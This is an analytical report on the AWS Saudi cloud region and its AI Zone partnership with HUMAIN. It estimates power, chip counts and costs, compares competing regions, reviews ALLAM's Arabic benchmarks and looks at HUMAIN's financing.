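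That record is reassuring for an ordinary hospital, whose patient files are of little interest to American prosecutors, but less so for a defence or energy ministry, for which one disclosure could be serious. Such a customer could keep its own encryption keys, so that AWS could hand over only encrypted files, but this would not help if the US government ordered AWS to stop serving the customer. Saudi Arabia will therefore probably keep its most sensitive data with local providers even if AWS gets Class C.

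Saudi authorities can get at data in the region more directly, because the buildings and some of the staff are in Saudi Arabia. The Personal Data Protection Law allows organisations to disclose personal data to public bodies for security purposes or to meet judicial requirements. In many cases the authorities could order a customer, such as a hospital or bank, to hand over its own records without involving AWS. Encryption would not prevent this, because the customer holds the keys.

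Human rights groups have objected to cloud regions in Saudi Arabia for this reason. In 2021, Access Now, Human Rights Watch and others called on Google to halt its plans for a Saudi region, and Human Rights Watch later asked Microsoft to suspend its own. They cited the kingdom's record of spying on and imprisoning critics, and its broad cybercrime and terrorism laws, which courts have applied to peaceful speech. Google said it had commissioned an independent human rights assessment and acted on it, but did not publish the assessment. The same argument applies to AWS, though these campaigns concerned its competitors.

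The people most at risk are probably users of messaging, social media or dating services whose operators choose to store data in the kingdom, rather than the hospital's patients. AWS promises that customers control the location of their data, but the customer in this case is the company that runs the service. Its users don't choose the region and may never learn which one the company picked.

Keeping data abroad does not fully protect it either. In 2022, a US jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, who had worked for Twitter in the United States, of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent after he passed on information about users. Still, secretly recruiting an employee abroad is harder and riskier for a government than serving a legal order at home, so the groups' concern about location is reasonable.

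Some governments try to solve such conflicts with a data embassy, a data centre in another country that remains under the home country's law. Mboizi cites a CNBC report of December 2025 that Saudi Arabia was interested in having one. A data embassy requires an agreement between the two governments, and nothing Amazon has announced gives the AWS region that status. The region's customers would remain subject to Saudi law, and AWS would remain subject to both Saudi and US law.

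### The other cloud regions in Saudi Arabia

The table shows where AWS and three of its competitors in the kingdom stood at the end of November 2026, mainly from آيفينيكس.

| Provider | Location | Status | CST class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Jeddah and Riyadh | Open; Jeddah since 2020 | C |
| Google | Dammam | Open since November 2023 | C |
| Microsoft | Dammam | Promised for November 2026; still "coming soon" on 28 November | Not stated at launch announcement |
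| AWS | City not announced | Due in December 2026 | Not stated at launch announcement |

Oracle says it was the first major cloud provider in the kingdom to get Class C. It is also the only one of these four companies with two Saudi regions. A bank can run its systems in Riyadh and keep a second copy in Jeddah, far enough away to survive a disaster in the capital, without sending anything abroad.

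Google's region has passed the NCA's assessment. Customers with a billing address in Saudi Arabia have to buy through CNTXT, Google's exclusive reseller there, while foreign customers need an invoiced account. Amazon has not announced an exclusive reseller for its region, so existing AWS customers may find it simpler to start using.

Microsoft's plan is the closest to AWS's. Microsoft (2026) promised three availability zones and local storage for "eligible workloads and data", a phrase that leaves room for exceptions. Like AWS, it had not published a list of services for the opening. آيفينيكس also found that Microsoft listed no second region paired with the Saudi one for disaster recovery.

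AWS's main advantage is probably its existing customers. A company that already runs its software on AWS in Bahrain or Frankfurt can move to the Saudi region with fairly few changes if the region offers the services it uses, while moving to Oracle or Google could require rewriting parts of the software. AWS's main weakness is that it will have only one Saudi region, with all three zones within 100 kilometres of one another. A customer that must keep its data in the kingdom but wants a copy further away will have to store that copy in its own data centre or with another provider.

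## What 50 megawatts of AI capacity can hold

Fifty megawatts is enough for about 16,000 of the Nvidia GPUs that HUMAIN plans to install in 2026 and 2027, or perhaps twice as many of Amazon's Trainium3 chips. It is far too little for the 150,000 accelerators that AWS and HUMAIN announced in November 2025. That many Nvidia GPUs would need more than 300 megawatts, and probably over 450 if most were the newest kind.

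### The Nvidia racks

The GB300 is the only Nvidia product that AWS and HUMAIN have named for the AI Zone. It usually comes as the GB300 NVL72, a rack about the size of a large refrigerator that contains 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors to manage their work.

According to NVIDIA, each GPU has 288 gigabytes of fast memory, or about 20 terabytes for the rack. A model has to be loaded into this memory before it can run. A model with a trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) needs about 500 gigabytes at four bits per parameter. That is too much for one GPU but only a small part of the rack's memory, and the rest can hold users' ongoing conversations.

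Large models also need fast links, because the GPUs working on one model constantly exchange results. Inside a rack, Nvidia's NVLink connections carry about 900 gigabytes a second in each direction for each GPU. The network between racks carries 800 gigabits, or 100 gigabytes, a second. Engineers therefore try to keep the parts of a job that exchange the most data inside one rack.

*NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, a data sheet from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, lists 1,400 watts for the GPU alone. The other processors, network equipment and power losses bring the total to about 2.12 kilowatts per GPU. In *Advancements in AI Factory with NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra*, a set of Nvidia slides, Yang (2025) gives a nearly identical planning figure of 2.13 kilowatts per GPU, or 19.6 megawatts for 9,216 GPUs. Those GPUs fill 128 racks, which use 17.6 megawatts, or about 137 kilowatts each, and the supporting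 racks use the other 2 megawatts.

### Amazon's Trainium chips

AWS designs Trainium chips for its own data centres and rents them out. Trainium2 is fairly modest, with 96 gigabytes of memory and a power draw of about 500 watts, according to SemiAnalysis. Its successor, Trainium3, became generally available in December 2025.

*AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* (Patel, Nishball and Chu, 2025) describes two main Trainium3 systems, one with 64 chips in two air-cooled racks and one with 144 chips in two liquid-cooled racks. Each chip has 144 gigabytes of memory, half as much as a GB300 GPU, so the 144-chip system has about as much memory in total as one GB300 rack.

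Trainium3's links to the other chips in its system are faster than the GB300's, at 1.2 terabytes a second in each direction. But most Trainium3 racks get only 200 gigabits a second per chip on the wider network, a quarter of the GB300's speed. AWS considers that enough for inference. For large training jobs, it expects customers to divide the work so that less data crosses the network, which takes skilled programmers.

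AWS advertises up to 4.4 times as much computing power for the large Trainium3 system as for the equivalent Trainium2 system, according to NAND Research's *AWS Trainium3*. Much of the increase comes from using 144 chips instead of 64. Each chip is also about twice as fast as its predecessor, but only with 8-bit numbers. Patel and colleagues found no improvement with the 16-bit numbers that most people outside the top laboratories use for training.

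Amazon does not appear to have published Trainium3's power draw. The best clue is a pre-launch statement by an AWS vice-president in Fierce Network's *AWS is developing a new high-power AI chip* that chips above 1,000 watts need liquid cooling and that Trainium3 would need it. AWS later built an air-cooled version too, so the chip probably draws around 1,000 watts. Supporting equipment adds about 50% to the power needed for a GB300 GPU. If the same holds for Amazon's chips, each Trainium3 needs about 1.5 kilowatts in total and each Trainium2 about 0.75.

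### Newer chips that could arrive by 2028

The GB300 will be an old product by 2028. AWS is free to install something newer, because Amazon had stopped naming a model by August 2026.

The obvious candidate is Vera Rubin, the generation after the GB300. NVIDIA reported in 2026 that Vera Rubin racks were already running at Google, Microsoft, Oracle and others. Each rack also has 72 GPUs, but NVIDIA plans for 227 kilowatts per rack at the highest power setting, about 65% more than for a GB300 rack. That is 3.15 kilowatts per GPU, excluding the network between racks.

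A newer AI Zone would therefore have fewer chips but do far more work. The cloud company CoreWeave ran the DeepSeek-R1 model on Vera Rubin and generated ten times as much text per megawatt as on the previous generation of Nvidia racks. The result covers only one model, and both companies that published it profit from Vera Rubin. But even a threefold gain would easily make up for the smaller number of chips.

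Nvidia's March 2025 roadmap included two more generations, Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028. In *Amazon's Trainium3 throws down the gauntlet in the AI chip wars* (2025), Introl expected Amazon's Trainium4 in late 2026 or early 2027. Patel and colleagues expected Trainium4 to have twice the memory of Trainium3, but warned that the version using Nvidia's NVLink could be delayed.

### How many chips fit

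HUMAIN's latest deal with Nvidia gives the most relevant rate, since it is for the same country and roughly the same years. According to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026), HUMAIN plans to add up to 84 megawatts, which it estimates at about 27,000 GPUs. The calculation is short:

- 84 megawatts ÷ 27,000 GPUs = 3.1 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of supporting equipment.
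- 50 megawatts ÷ 3.1 kilowatts = about 16,000 GPUs.
- 150,000 GPUs × 3.1 kilowatts = about 467 megawatts.
- 50 megawatts ÷ 150,000 accelerators = 0.33 kilowatts each.

The last figure rules out fitting all 150,000 accelerators into 50 megawatts. A Trainium2, the lowest-power chip discussed here, draws about 0.5 kilowatts by itself, so 150,000 of them would need 75 megawatts without any networking equipment. Each of these Nvidia GPUs contains two large pieces of silicon, which Nvidia has sometimes counted separately. If AWS and HUMAIN did the same, their figure would mean 75,000 GPUs, which would still need about 233 megawatts.

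The 3.1-kilowatt rate is an average of two phases in HUMAIN's deal. The first phase uses the HGX B300, a Blackwell system with the same generation of GPU as the GB300 but in smaller servers. The second uses Vera Rubin. The table compares the two phases with three other projects.

| Project | Power | GPUs | Power per GPU | GPUs in 50 MW at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HUMAIN, Blackwell phase | 14 MW | 6,000 | 2.3 kW | 21,400 |
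| HUMAIN, Vera Rubin phase | 70 MW | 21,000 | 3.3 kW | 15,000 |
| HUMAIN's first data centre, as planned in 2025 | 50 MW | 18,000 | 2.8 kW | 18,000 |
| An AI cloud provider expanding in Australia | 132 MW | 55,000 | 2.4 kW | 20,800 |
| Noetra, Japan (Vera Rubin) | 140 MW | 27,500 | 5.1 kW | 9,800 |

The third row is a useful check because HUMAIN's chief executive, Tareq Amin, was describing a site of exactly 50 megawatts. EnterpriseAM reported the plan from his Financial Times interview. The Australian figures are from Converge Digest.

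The Japanese project is the outlier. *Nvidia and Japan unveil world's first national AI infrastructure* (James, 2026) reported 382 Vera Rubin racks, which would use about 87 of the 140 megawatts at 227 kilowatts each. The rest must be for networks, storage, cooling and perhaps spare capacity, so the 140 megawatts is probably the whole site's power.

### Power for the computers or for the whole site

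Amazon has not said whether its 50 megawatts is IT load or whole-site power. Developing Telecoms' *AWS expands Humain AI Zone plans, Saudi Arabia cloud region on track* (2026) called it "50MW of load capacity", which suggests IT load. But the word "load" does not appear in Amazon's text and may be the writer's choice.

The next table shows how much this matters. The whole-site column assumes that cooling and other overheads take 10 of the 50 megawatts. The Trainium rows use the rough power estimates above.

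| Chips | Power per chip | If 50 MW is for computers alone | If 50 MW is for the whole site | Power for 150,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 | 2.1 kW | 23,500 | 18,800 | 319 MW |
| HUMAIN's October mix | 3.1 kW | 16,100 | 12,900 | 467 MW |
| Vera Rubin | 3.3 kW | 15,000 | 12,000 | 500 MW |
| Trainium3 | 1.5 kW | 33,300 | 26,700 | 225 MW |
| Trainium2 | 0.75 kW | 66,700 | 53,300 | 113 MW |
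| Half the power to HUMAIN's mix, half to Trainium3 | 2.0 kW on average | 24,700 | 19,800 | 304 MW |

The mixed fleet in the last row is closest to what AWS has described. It would have about 8,000 Nvidia GPUs and 16,700 Trainium3 chips if all the power went to computers. AWS has not said how it will divide the power.

If AWS filled 50 megawatts of IT load with Trainium3 instead of GB300s, it would have about 40% more chips but less computing power. The site would do about 30% fewer 8-bit calculations per second, based on Introl's figure for Trainium3 and SemiAnalysis' for the GB300. AWS may still prefer Trainium3 because its own chips can be cheaper per calculation.

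The table also assumes that HUMAIN's 84 megawatts is IT load, and the Vera Rubin phase provides some evidence for that. It works out at 3.33 kilowatts per GPU, of which the rack alone accounts for up to 3.15. The difference is less than 6%, which is hardly enough for the network and too little to also cover cooling in Riyadh. The Blackwell phase is harder to interpret, because HUMAIN's figure is 2.3 kilowatts per GPU, while NVIDIA gives 14.5 kilowatts for an eight-GPU B300 system, or 1.8 per GPU. The extra power could include some cooling. If HUMAIN's 84 megawatts included cooling and Amazon's 50 did not, 50 megawatts would hold about 20,000 GPUs instead of 16,000.

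Heat will also affect the total. Vera Rubin can be cooled by liquid as warm as 45°C. In a mild climate, fans can cool that liquid by blowing outside air over the pipes, without chillers, the large refrigeration machines that use much of a data centre's cooling power. This works only if the air is clearly cooler than the liquid, and Riyadh's summer afternoons often pass 43°C. NVIDIA expects a site in Arizona to need extra cooling for much of the year and chillers on the hottest days, and Riyadh would probably be similar.

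Operators normally reserve enough electricity for every rack to run at its maximum, though the racks rarely all do so at once. NVIDIA sells a software system that moves unused power between racks, and says a site designed for it can hold up to 40% more GPUs, mainly when running inference. NVIDIA also builds energy storage into GB300 racks to smooth out short surges, so a site can plan for power use closer to the average. The full 40% gain would raise the estimate from 16,000 GPUs to about 22,500.

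### How the two promises fit together

Amazon announced "up to 150,000 AI accelerators", including both Nvidia GB300s and Trainium chips, but HUMAIN (2025) wrote on the same day that AWS would deploy and manage up to 150,000 Nvidia GPUs. If all 150,000 were Nvidia GPUs, the AI Zone would need between 319 and 500 megawatts, depending on the GPU generation. If a large share were Trainium, it might need 200 to 300 megawatts. In either case, 50 megawatts would power only a fraction of the planned chips.

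Both promises are only ceilings, so they don't strictly contradict each other. There are three plausible explanations for the gap.

The 50 megawatts could be a first phase, which would fit Amin's talk of a multi-gigawatt journey. AWS and HUMAIN never gave a date for the 150,000 chips, so they could install 16,000 by 2028 and the rest later. In September 2026, الاقتصادية still presented both numbers as current. But Amazon has never called the 50 megawatts a phase or given a size or date for a second one.

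Another possibility is that AWS and HUMAIN cut the plan. The August statement left out the 150,000 GPUs, and 50 megawatts is only about a tenth of the power they would need at HUMAIN's rate. Companies rarely announce reductions openly. Amazon presented the 50 megawatts as part of "an expanded strategic collaboration", and Developing Telecoms reported that AWS had expanded its plans. But the collaboration can expand, for example through new software sales, even if the data centre shrinks.

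The 50 megawatts could also be AWS's share of a larger site. Amazon promised capacity "in" the AI Zone, so HUMAIN or others could have more there. This seems the least likely of the three possibilities, because HUMAIN said AWS would run all 150,000 chips.

The companies probably intend the 50 megawatts as a first phase. But until AWS and HUMAIN give a date for the rest, it differs little from a cut for a customer or an investor. US export approval also limits the project. In November 2025, the United States authorised HUMAIN to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, which is plenty for 50 megawatts but less than a quarter of 150,000.

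### The other 50 megawatts

HUMAIN's October deal includes a separate 50 megawatts that are easy to confuse with the AI Zone. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported that this capacity would go to an unnamed US customer. The remaining 20 megawatts of Vera Rubin systems are for HUMAIN's own cloud service. According to EconoTimes, the target date for the US customer is June 2027, and both Vera Rubin projects still depend on final agreements.

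Nobody has identified AWS as the customer, though it would fit the description in some ways. It is American, it wants the latest Nvidia chips in Saudi Arabia, and June 2027 is within "by 2028". One reason to doubt the match is that Vera Rubin systems would take up all 50 megawatts in the October deal, while the AI Zone's 50 megawatts must also have room for Trainium. HUMAIN has other American partners too, including Elon Musk's xAI. It also has not said whether the 84 megawatts is new or counts towards its earlier targets, so adding the figures could count the same capacity twice.

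### What $5 billion would normally buy

Dividing the joint plan's $5 billion by 50 megawatts gives $100 million per megawatt, about twice the usual price of an AI data centre, including chips.

SemiAnalysis estimates that a very large buyer such as AWS pays $2.31 an hour to own and run one GB300 GPU, including the servers, data centre space, electricity and borrowing costs. That is about $20,200 a year. At 2.12 kilowatts per GPU, 50 megawatts would hold roughly 23,600 GPUs, which would cost about $480 million a year. Over five years, a reasonable working life for such chips, the total would be $2.4 billion, or $48 million per megawatt.

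This figure includes five years of electricity and financing as well as construction, and costs in Saudi Arabia may differ. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a similar figure for building a site when he told investors in August 2025 that a complete one-gigawatt AI data centre cost $50 billion to $60 billion, or $50 million to $60 million per megawatt.

Amin's own estimate looks much lower. He told the Financial Times in 2025 that 6.6 gigawatts would cost about $77 billion, or $11.7 million per megawatt. At that price, HUMAIN's first 50-megawatt data centre would cost $585 million, which is $32,500 for each of its 18,000 GPUs, including the building, power and cooling. That is too little for a finished AI site, so he was probably leaving out the chips.

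The gap suggests that the $5 billion was not for 50 megawatts alone. Much of the difference could be several years of the AWS services that Amazon included in the sum. The money could also be for a bigger site. At $50 million per megawatt, $5 billion would pay for about 100 megawatts, or 32,000 GPUs at HUMAIN's rate of GPUs per megawatt.

Running 150,000 Nvidia GPUs would take about 467 megawatts, and that much capacity would cost more than $23 billion at the same price. The $5 billion is far too little for that, though it is more than 50 megawatts would cost. If AWS and HUMAIN still intend to install all 150,000, they will need either several times as much money or mostly Trainium chips, which are cheaper.

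### What the site could train and serve

Sixteen thousand GPUs would make a substantial AI facility, though not one for training the largest models of 2026. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, one of the best openly available models of 2024, on about the same number of H100s, an older Nvidia chip. The training took 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations.

A GB300 GPU can do 2.5 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second with 16-bit numbers. Real training runs reach only part of that speed, because chips wait for data and for one another. At 40% of the maximum, 16,000 GPUs would do 1.6 × 10¹⁹ calculations a second and finish Meta's job in about four weeks. The estimate is cautious, since most of the GPUs in HUMAIN's October mix are faster than a GB300.

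Newer models need far more computation. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations to train Grok 4 in 2025. The same 16,000 GPUs would take about a year to do that, which is too long for a developer whose competitors release new models every few months. The AI Zone would be better suited to training smaller models, such as HUMAIN's Arabic ones, and to adapting models that others have trained.

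Inference is probably the more natural use. A token is a word or part of a word, and 1,000 tokens a second per GPU should be a modest rate for a mid-sized model. At that rate, the site would produce 16 million tokens a second, enough to write 320,000 answers at once, each at 50 tokens a second. DeepInfra, an American company that runs AI models for other businesses, processes nearly 5 trillion tokens a week, or about 8 million a second, according to NVIDIA. That figure probably includes text that users send in, which takes less work per token than writing an answer. So 50 megawatts could support a substantial regional business, and Vera Rubin or its successors would raise the output considerably.

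The AI Zone is small compared with the largest sites. In late 2025, Epoch AI expected five American data centres to reach about one gigawatt each during 2026, twenty times the AI Zone's 50 megawatts. One was the Indiana campus that Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic. Patel and colleagues put the largest groups of linked data centres at around 524,000 chips in late 2025, more than thirty times the AI Zone's likely 16,000.

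Planned sites are larger still. The data centre company Nscale said in an announcement carried by AAP that the power supply of its planned West Virginia campus could grow to more than eight gigawatts. NVIDIA (2026) and its partners intend to build up to two gigawatts across Australia by 2027. The AI Zone is also one of the smaller projects in HUMAIN's plans. The flagship data centre that HUMAIN and xAI announced in November 2025 would have at least 500 megawatts, and Fierce Network's *HUMAIN taps AMD, Cisco and Together AI* reported a phase of up to 250 megawatts with AMD chips, starting in 2027.

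## How AWS and HUMAIN sell services through each other

HUMAIN has agreed to resell AWS's cloud services, and AWS has agreed to offer HUMAIN's Arabic model and software to its customers worldwide. The companies have kept most of the terms private. As of early December 2026, HUMAIN Fabric, a data platform, was the only HUMAIN product clearly on sale through AWS.

### HUMAIN as a reseller of AWS

In November 2025, Amazon said HUMAIN would join the AWS Solution Provider Program, which is for companies that resell AWS services. These resellers can bill customers directly, combine AWS services with their own and earn discounts. The discounts depend on a reseller's technical qualifications and the new business it brings in, according to Ayad's *Introducing the AWS Solution Provider Program for APN Consulting Partners*. Customers still have their own terms with AWS.

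Suppose a Saudi retailer buys $1 million of AWS services through HUMAIN, and AWS gives HUMAIN a 5% discount. HUMAIN would pay AWS $950,000 and could keep the other $50,000 or pass some of it on to the retailer. Neither company has published the real discount. HUMAIN could also charge for its own work, such as moving the retailer's software to the cloud.

This is an ordinary arrangement, and Amazon has not said that HUMAIN will be its only Saudi reseller. HUMAIN belongs to the state, which should help it sell to ministries and state-owned companies. The arrangement gives AWS a well-connected local seller and lets HUMAIN offer a large catalogue of cloud services that it didn't have to build.

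Amazon also describes AWS as HUMAIN's "preferred AI partner" globally, but has not defined the term. It does not mean exclusive, since HUMAIN (2026) announced a long-term collaboration with Microsoft on 26 August, five days before AWS's statement at LEAP. HUMAIN also sells access to AI models through its own platform, HUMAIN Node, which competes with Amazon Bedrock. *HUMAIN CEO unveils December AI stack rollout, HUMAIN+ launch plans for 2027* (Alhamawi, 2026) reports that HUMAIN said in November 2026 it would own its entire "stack", the layers of technology from data centres to finished software. That goal is hard to reconcile with relying on AWS, although HUMAIN is big enough to try both.

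The promise to serve customers worldwide covers both renting out chips in Riyadh to foreign companies and selling HUMAIN's software abroad. That software can run in any AWS region and may never use a Saudi data centre.

Distance is only a small obstacle to the chip business. It is harder to give a German company a reason to choose Riyadh over the AWS data centres in Frankfurt. Low prices or a shortage of chips in Europe could provide one, but the companies have not published prices for the AI Zone.

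### Who owns the chips

AWS and HUMAIN have not disclosed who will own the AI Zone's chips, how they will split the revenue, whether either has promised to buy a minimum amount, or who will bear the loss if capacity goes unused. In November 2025, Amin mentioned "a groundbreaking commercial model" but did not explain it.

The best clue is AWS executive Tanuja Randery's statement in the same release that AWS was combining its technology with HUMAIN's "local expertise and investment". This suggests that HUMAIN would pay for much of the site, but doesn't indicate which equipment it would own.

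If HUMAIN owned the chips and AWS ran them, HUMAIN would bear most of the loss from weak demand, unless AWS had guaranteed it a minimum payment. If AWS owned them, AWS would bear that risk, unless HUMAIN had promised to buy a certain amount of computing. The companies could also split the hardware, perhaps with AWS owning the Trainium chips and HUMAIN buying the Nvidia GPUs, as it already does for other projects.

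At SemiAnalysis's rate, 50 megawatts of GB300 GPUs would cost about $480 million a year to own and run. If half of them had no customers, the owner would lose up to $240 million a year, minus some savings on electricity. The chips would also lose value while the owner waited for demand to recover, as faster ones came out.

### ALLAM, the Arabic model

ALLAM began as a project of SDAIA, the Saudi data authority, before HUMAIN existed. *ALLaM* (2024), the original research paper, covers models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The researchers trained some versions from scratch and made others by training existing models further on Arabic and English text.

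The second method began by adding Arabic words and word pieces to the model's vocabulary. A model built mainly for English breaks an Arabic word into many small fragments, which makes reading and writing Arabic slower and more expensive. *ALLaM* reports that the models learned Arabic this way without forgetting much English, and that translated text helped.

HUMAIN (2025) launched its current flagship model, the 34-billion-parameter ALLAM 34B, in August 2025 inside HUMAIN Chat, a chatbot app at first available only in Saudi Arabia. Ismail (2025) reported in *Humain to launch ALLaM, 1st fully locally-built Arabic AI Model* that a team of 40 researchers with PhDs built the model in the kingdom, using private data that HUMAIN says it will never release. Ismail also reported that the model has "cultural and political safeguards" for the region. Some Saudi customers will want these safeguards,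 which could also make the model less useful for journalism or political research.

Amazon said in August 2026 that ALLAM would "soon" be available on Bedrock, but did not specify the version. As of 6 December, neither company appears to have announced that it is available. AWS does not need to wait for the AI Zone before offering it. At 16 bits per parameter, the 34B model takes up 68 gigabytes, less than a quarter of the memory of one GB300 GPU, so AWS could run it on a few chips almost anywhere.

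Developers can already get ALLAM outside Bedrock. They can download the 7B version from Hugging Face's *ALLaM 7B Instruct preview* page and run it themselves on rented AWS servers. Microsoft's cloud also has a 7B version, listed as SDAIA's *ALLaM 2 7b instruct*.

### How good ALLAM is at Arabic

The small version of ALLAM is well behind the leading general models, even in Arabic. The 34B version is probably better, but there appears to be no independent test comparing it directly with those models.

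The clearest results for the 7B version come from *IslamicMMLU* (2026), which tested models in Arabic on the Quran, the sayings of the Prophet Muhammad, and Islamic law. OpenAI's GPT-5 beat ALLaM 7B on all 12 types of question. GPT-5's unweighted average across the 12 was 89%, while ALLaM's was 64%, about the same as the much older GPT-4's. HUMAIN advertises ALLAM 34B as "fluent in Islamic culture", so one might have expected the family to do well on this subject.

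The gap was wider in *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026), which tested models' cultural knowledge in conversations. ALLaM 7B scored between about 0.37 and 0.53 out of 1, and GPT-5 scored between 0.92 and 0.97.

These comparisons are somewhat unfair because GPT-5 cost far more to build. ALLaM 7B is competitive with Arabic models closer to its size. In *Are Arabic Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), it scored close to Jais-2-8B, an Abu Dhabi model, in most categories. It did worse than the 27-billion-parameter Fanar model in *Fanar 2.0* (2026), but Fanar's own developers ran that test.

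In the original paper, the 70B model scored 75.9% on a set of Arabic school exam questions and the 7B model made by the same method scored 66.9%, which gives a rough idea of how much size helps. ALLAM 34B also had newer training, which may have helped more than size did, but it would need an unusually large improvement to catch GPT-5, and OpenAI has released stronger models since.

*UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B* (Nacar, 2025) is the only independent study of ALLAM 34B itself. Nacar put 23 prompts to HUMAIN Chat five times each, in standard Arabic and five regional dialects, and had three leading AI models grade the 115 answers. Nacar called ALLAM "robust and culturally grounded". The study is small, and because it includes only ALLAM's answers, it cannot show whether another model would have done better. AI graders may also miss dialect mistakes that a native speaker would notice.

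Stanford University's Arabic leaderboard showed a similar pattern across a wider group of models. *HELM Arabic* (Mai, Taleb and Elhagry, 2025) reports that open models made specifically for Arabic, including ALLaM, did worse than general models on seven tests, and suggests that the Arabic models' age might explain it. Stanford produced the leaderboard with Arabic.AI, a language technology company whose own model came first. HUMAIN has since bought a stake in Arabic.AI, according to Wamda's *Arabic.AI secures strategic investment from HUMAIN* (2026). The investment could not have affected the 2025 results, but it is a reason to want other evaluators for later ones.

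HUMAIN also seems to want a stronger model than ALLAM. In September 2026 it released a preview of humain-m3, a 428-billion-parameter model commissioned from the Chinese company MiniMax. GDN Online reports that MiniMax started from one of its existing models and trained it further on more than a trillion tokens of Arabic. HUMAIN says humain-m3 had the highest average score on seven Arabic benchmarks among the leading models it tested. The preview is on HUMAIN Node, so AWS customers may end up with the weaker of HUMAIN's two Arabic models.

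ALLAM could still suit simple, high-volume jobs, such as sorting customer complaints, because a small model is cheap to run. A company choosing a model for harder work should test ALLAM against a general model on its own Arabic documents.

### Fabric, HUMAIN ONE and the government marketplace

HUMAIN Fabric connects AI agents to a company's data and controls what each agent can access. For example, a manufacturer might want an agent to identify late suppliers, but the order dates are in one system and the contracts in another. Fabric connects to both and labels the data, including any personal information. When the agent sends a query, Fabric checks which rows and columns it may read, returns only those, and logs the request. Agents connect to Fabric through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking AI models to data and tools, so agents from other companies can use Fabric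 too.

*HUMAIN Fabric* is listed on AWS Marketplace without a public price. Customers request a quote and then pay through their AWS bill. Support is by email. The page had no customer reviews as of August 2026, so buyers had only HUMAIN's description to rely on. None of this is unusual for new business software.

Fabric is one of five parts of HUMAIN ONE that HUMAIN lists. The others are a workspace for writing agents, a toolkit for developers, a quality checker and a security monitor. AWS Marketplace does not appear to have a listing for the whole system, which HUMAIN promised in May 2026. The only other HUMAIN product that turns up there is the *Saannda Test listing*, described as a "test SaaS product", which HUMAIN's staff presumably used to try out the system.

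The government marketplace is the least developed of these plans. In May 2025, Amazon said it and HUMAIN would work on a single catalogue where Saudi government bodies could find, install and manage AI agents. The companies repeated the plan in November 2025, but Amazon left it out of the August 2026 announcement. The catalogue could become valuable to HUMAIN, since whoever runs it may influence which software ministries buy.

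| Offer | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| HUMAIN Fabric on AWS Marketplace | Available, by private quote |
| ALLAM on Bedrock | Promised "soon"; no launch announced |
| HUMAIN ONE on AWS Marketplace | Promised in May 2026; no full listing found |
| Agent marketplace for government | Planned; no date |
| AWS services through HUMAIN | Planned in November 2025; no start date announced |
| AI Zone computing | Up to 50 megawatts by 2028 |

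### The named customers

No company has publicly signed up to use the AI Zone. In August 2026, Amazon named seven organisations that "will be running AI workloads on AWS", without saying whether they would use the Saudi region, the AI Zone or data centres abroad.

Four of the seven companies mainly use cloud services: the telecommunications company stc Group, the travel company Almosafer, the mobile phone brand Red Bull Mobile, and Abdul Latif Jameel, a family-owned business group best known for selling Toyotas. The other three, ZainTECH, Accenture and Tamkeen Technologies, are AWS partners, which generally help other organisations use AWS's services. ZainTECH's multiyear agreement is for that kind of work. Amazon did not give a value for that agreement or for its "strategic collaboration" with stc.

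Most of these companies will probably use the cloud region. Almosafer, for example, could keep its booking system there and use a model on Bedrock to answer travellers' questions. It would pay for the text the model processes and wouldn't need to rent a block of accelerators. The AI Zone is better suited to companies that train their own models or serve millions of users. HUMAIN is an obvious candidate, since it said in May 2025 that it planned to use AWS technology to build products for its own customers. If HUMAIN is the main user, the AI Zone's revenue will depend heavily on how well HUMAIN's products sell.

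### The training pledges

AWS has promised to train 100,000 Saudi citizens and 10,000 women, but has not published how many it has trained under either pledge.

Amazon and PIF announced the target of 100,000 in May 2025. The training was to cover cloud computing and generative AI, and to focus on two AWS certificates, one introductory and one for machine learning engineers. By August 2026, Amazon was describing the programme more loosely. It was "aiming" to train more than 100,000 people, and its named partner was the Ministry of Communications and Information Technology. The subjects now included logistics and retail, so courses outside cloud computing and AI could count towards the target.

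AWS started the women's programme in 2024 with the training company Skillsoft Global Knowledge, and announced the target of 10,000 women in May 2025. The women take Cloud Practitioner Essentials, a free introductory classroom course that is useful for someone in sales or management but does not qualify anyone as a cloud engineer. Amazon has not said whether these women count towards the 100,000, and neither target has a deadline.

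The only published count covers the Middle East, North Africa and Turkey, where Amazon said in August 2026 that it had "served" more than 680,000 people, about a third of its goal of two million by 2030. It did not give a Saudi share or say how many of those people had finished a course, passed an exam or found a job.

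## How HUMAIN builds, powers and finances its data centres

AWS expects HUMAIN to bring money and local expertise to the AI Zone, so the zone's 50 megawatts depend partly on HUMAIN's finances and how fast it can build. By early December 2026, HUMAIN had cash from a new shareholder, two signed loans, plenty of land and a data centre under construction on the Red Sea coast. It also had AI computers serving customers, though their capacity was probably only a small fraction of the three gigawatts it wants by 2030.

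### Money from the owners

PIF now owns 51% of HUMAIN, and Aramco, the state-controlled oil company, owns 49%. The two announced Aramco's acquisition on 1 November 2026, as *Aramco Acquires 49% Stake in HUMAIN* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) reported. Their joint statement, reprinted in *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (Abdel Azim, 2026), announces that the deal has closed.

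Aramco is to put in about 9.9 billion riyals ($2.6 billion) in cash during 2026, along with AI, computing and digital assets. The companies did not put a value on those assets or disclose how much of the cash Aramco had already paid.

The $2.6 billion in cash is a lot for a company founded in 2025, but small compared with HUMAIN's plans. A complete AI site with its chips costs roughly $50 million per megawatt, so the cash would buy about 52 megawatts, or one AI Zone. At that rate, three gigawatts would cost $150 billion. HUMAIN won't have to pay for all of that, because some customers will bring their own chips. But the buildings and their power and cooling systems alone cost about $10 million per megawatt, or $30 billion for three gigawatts.

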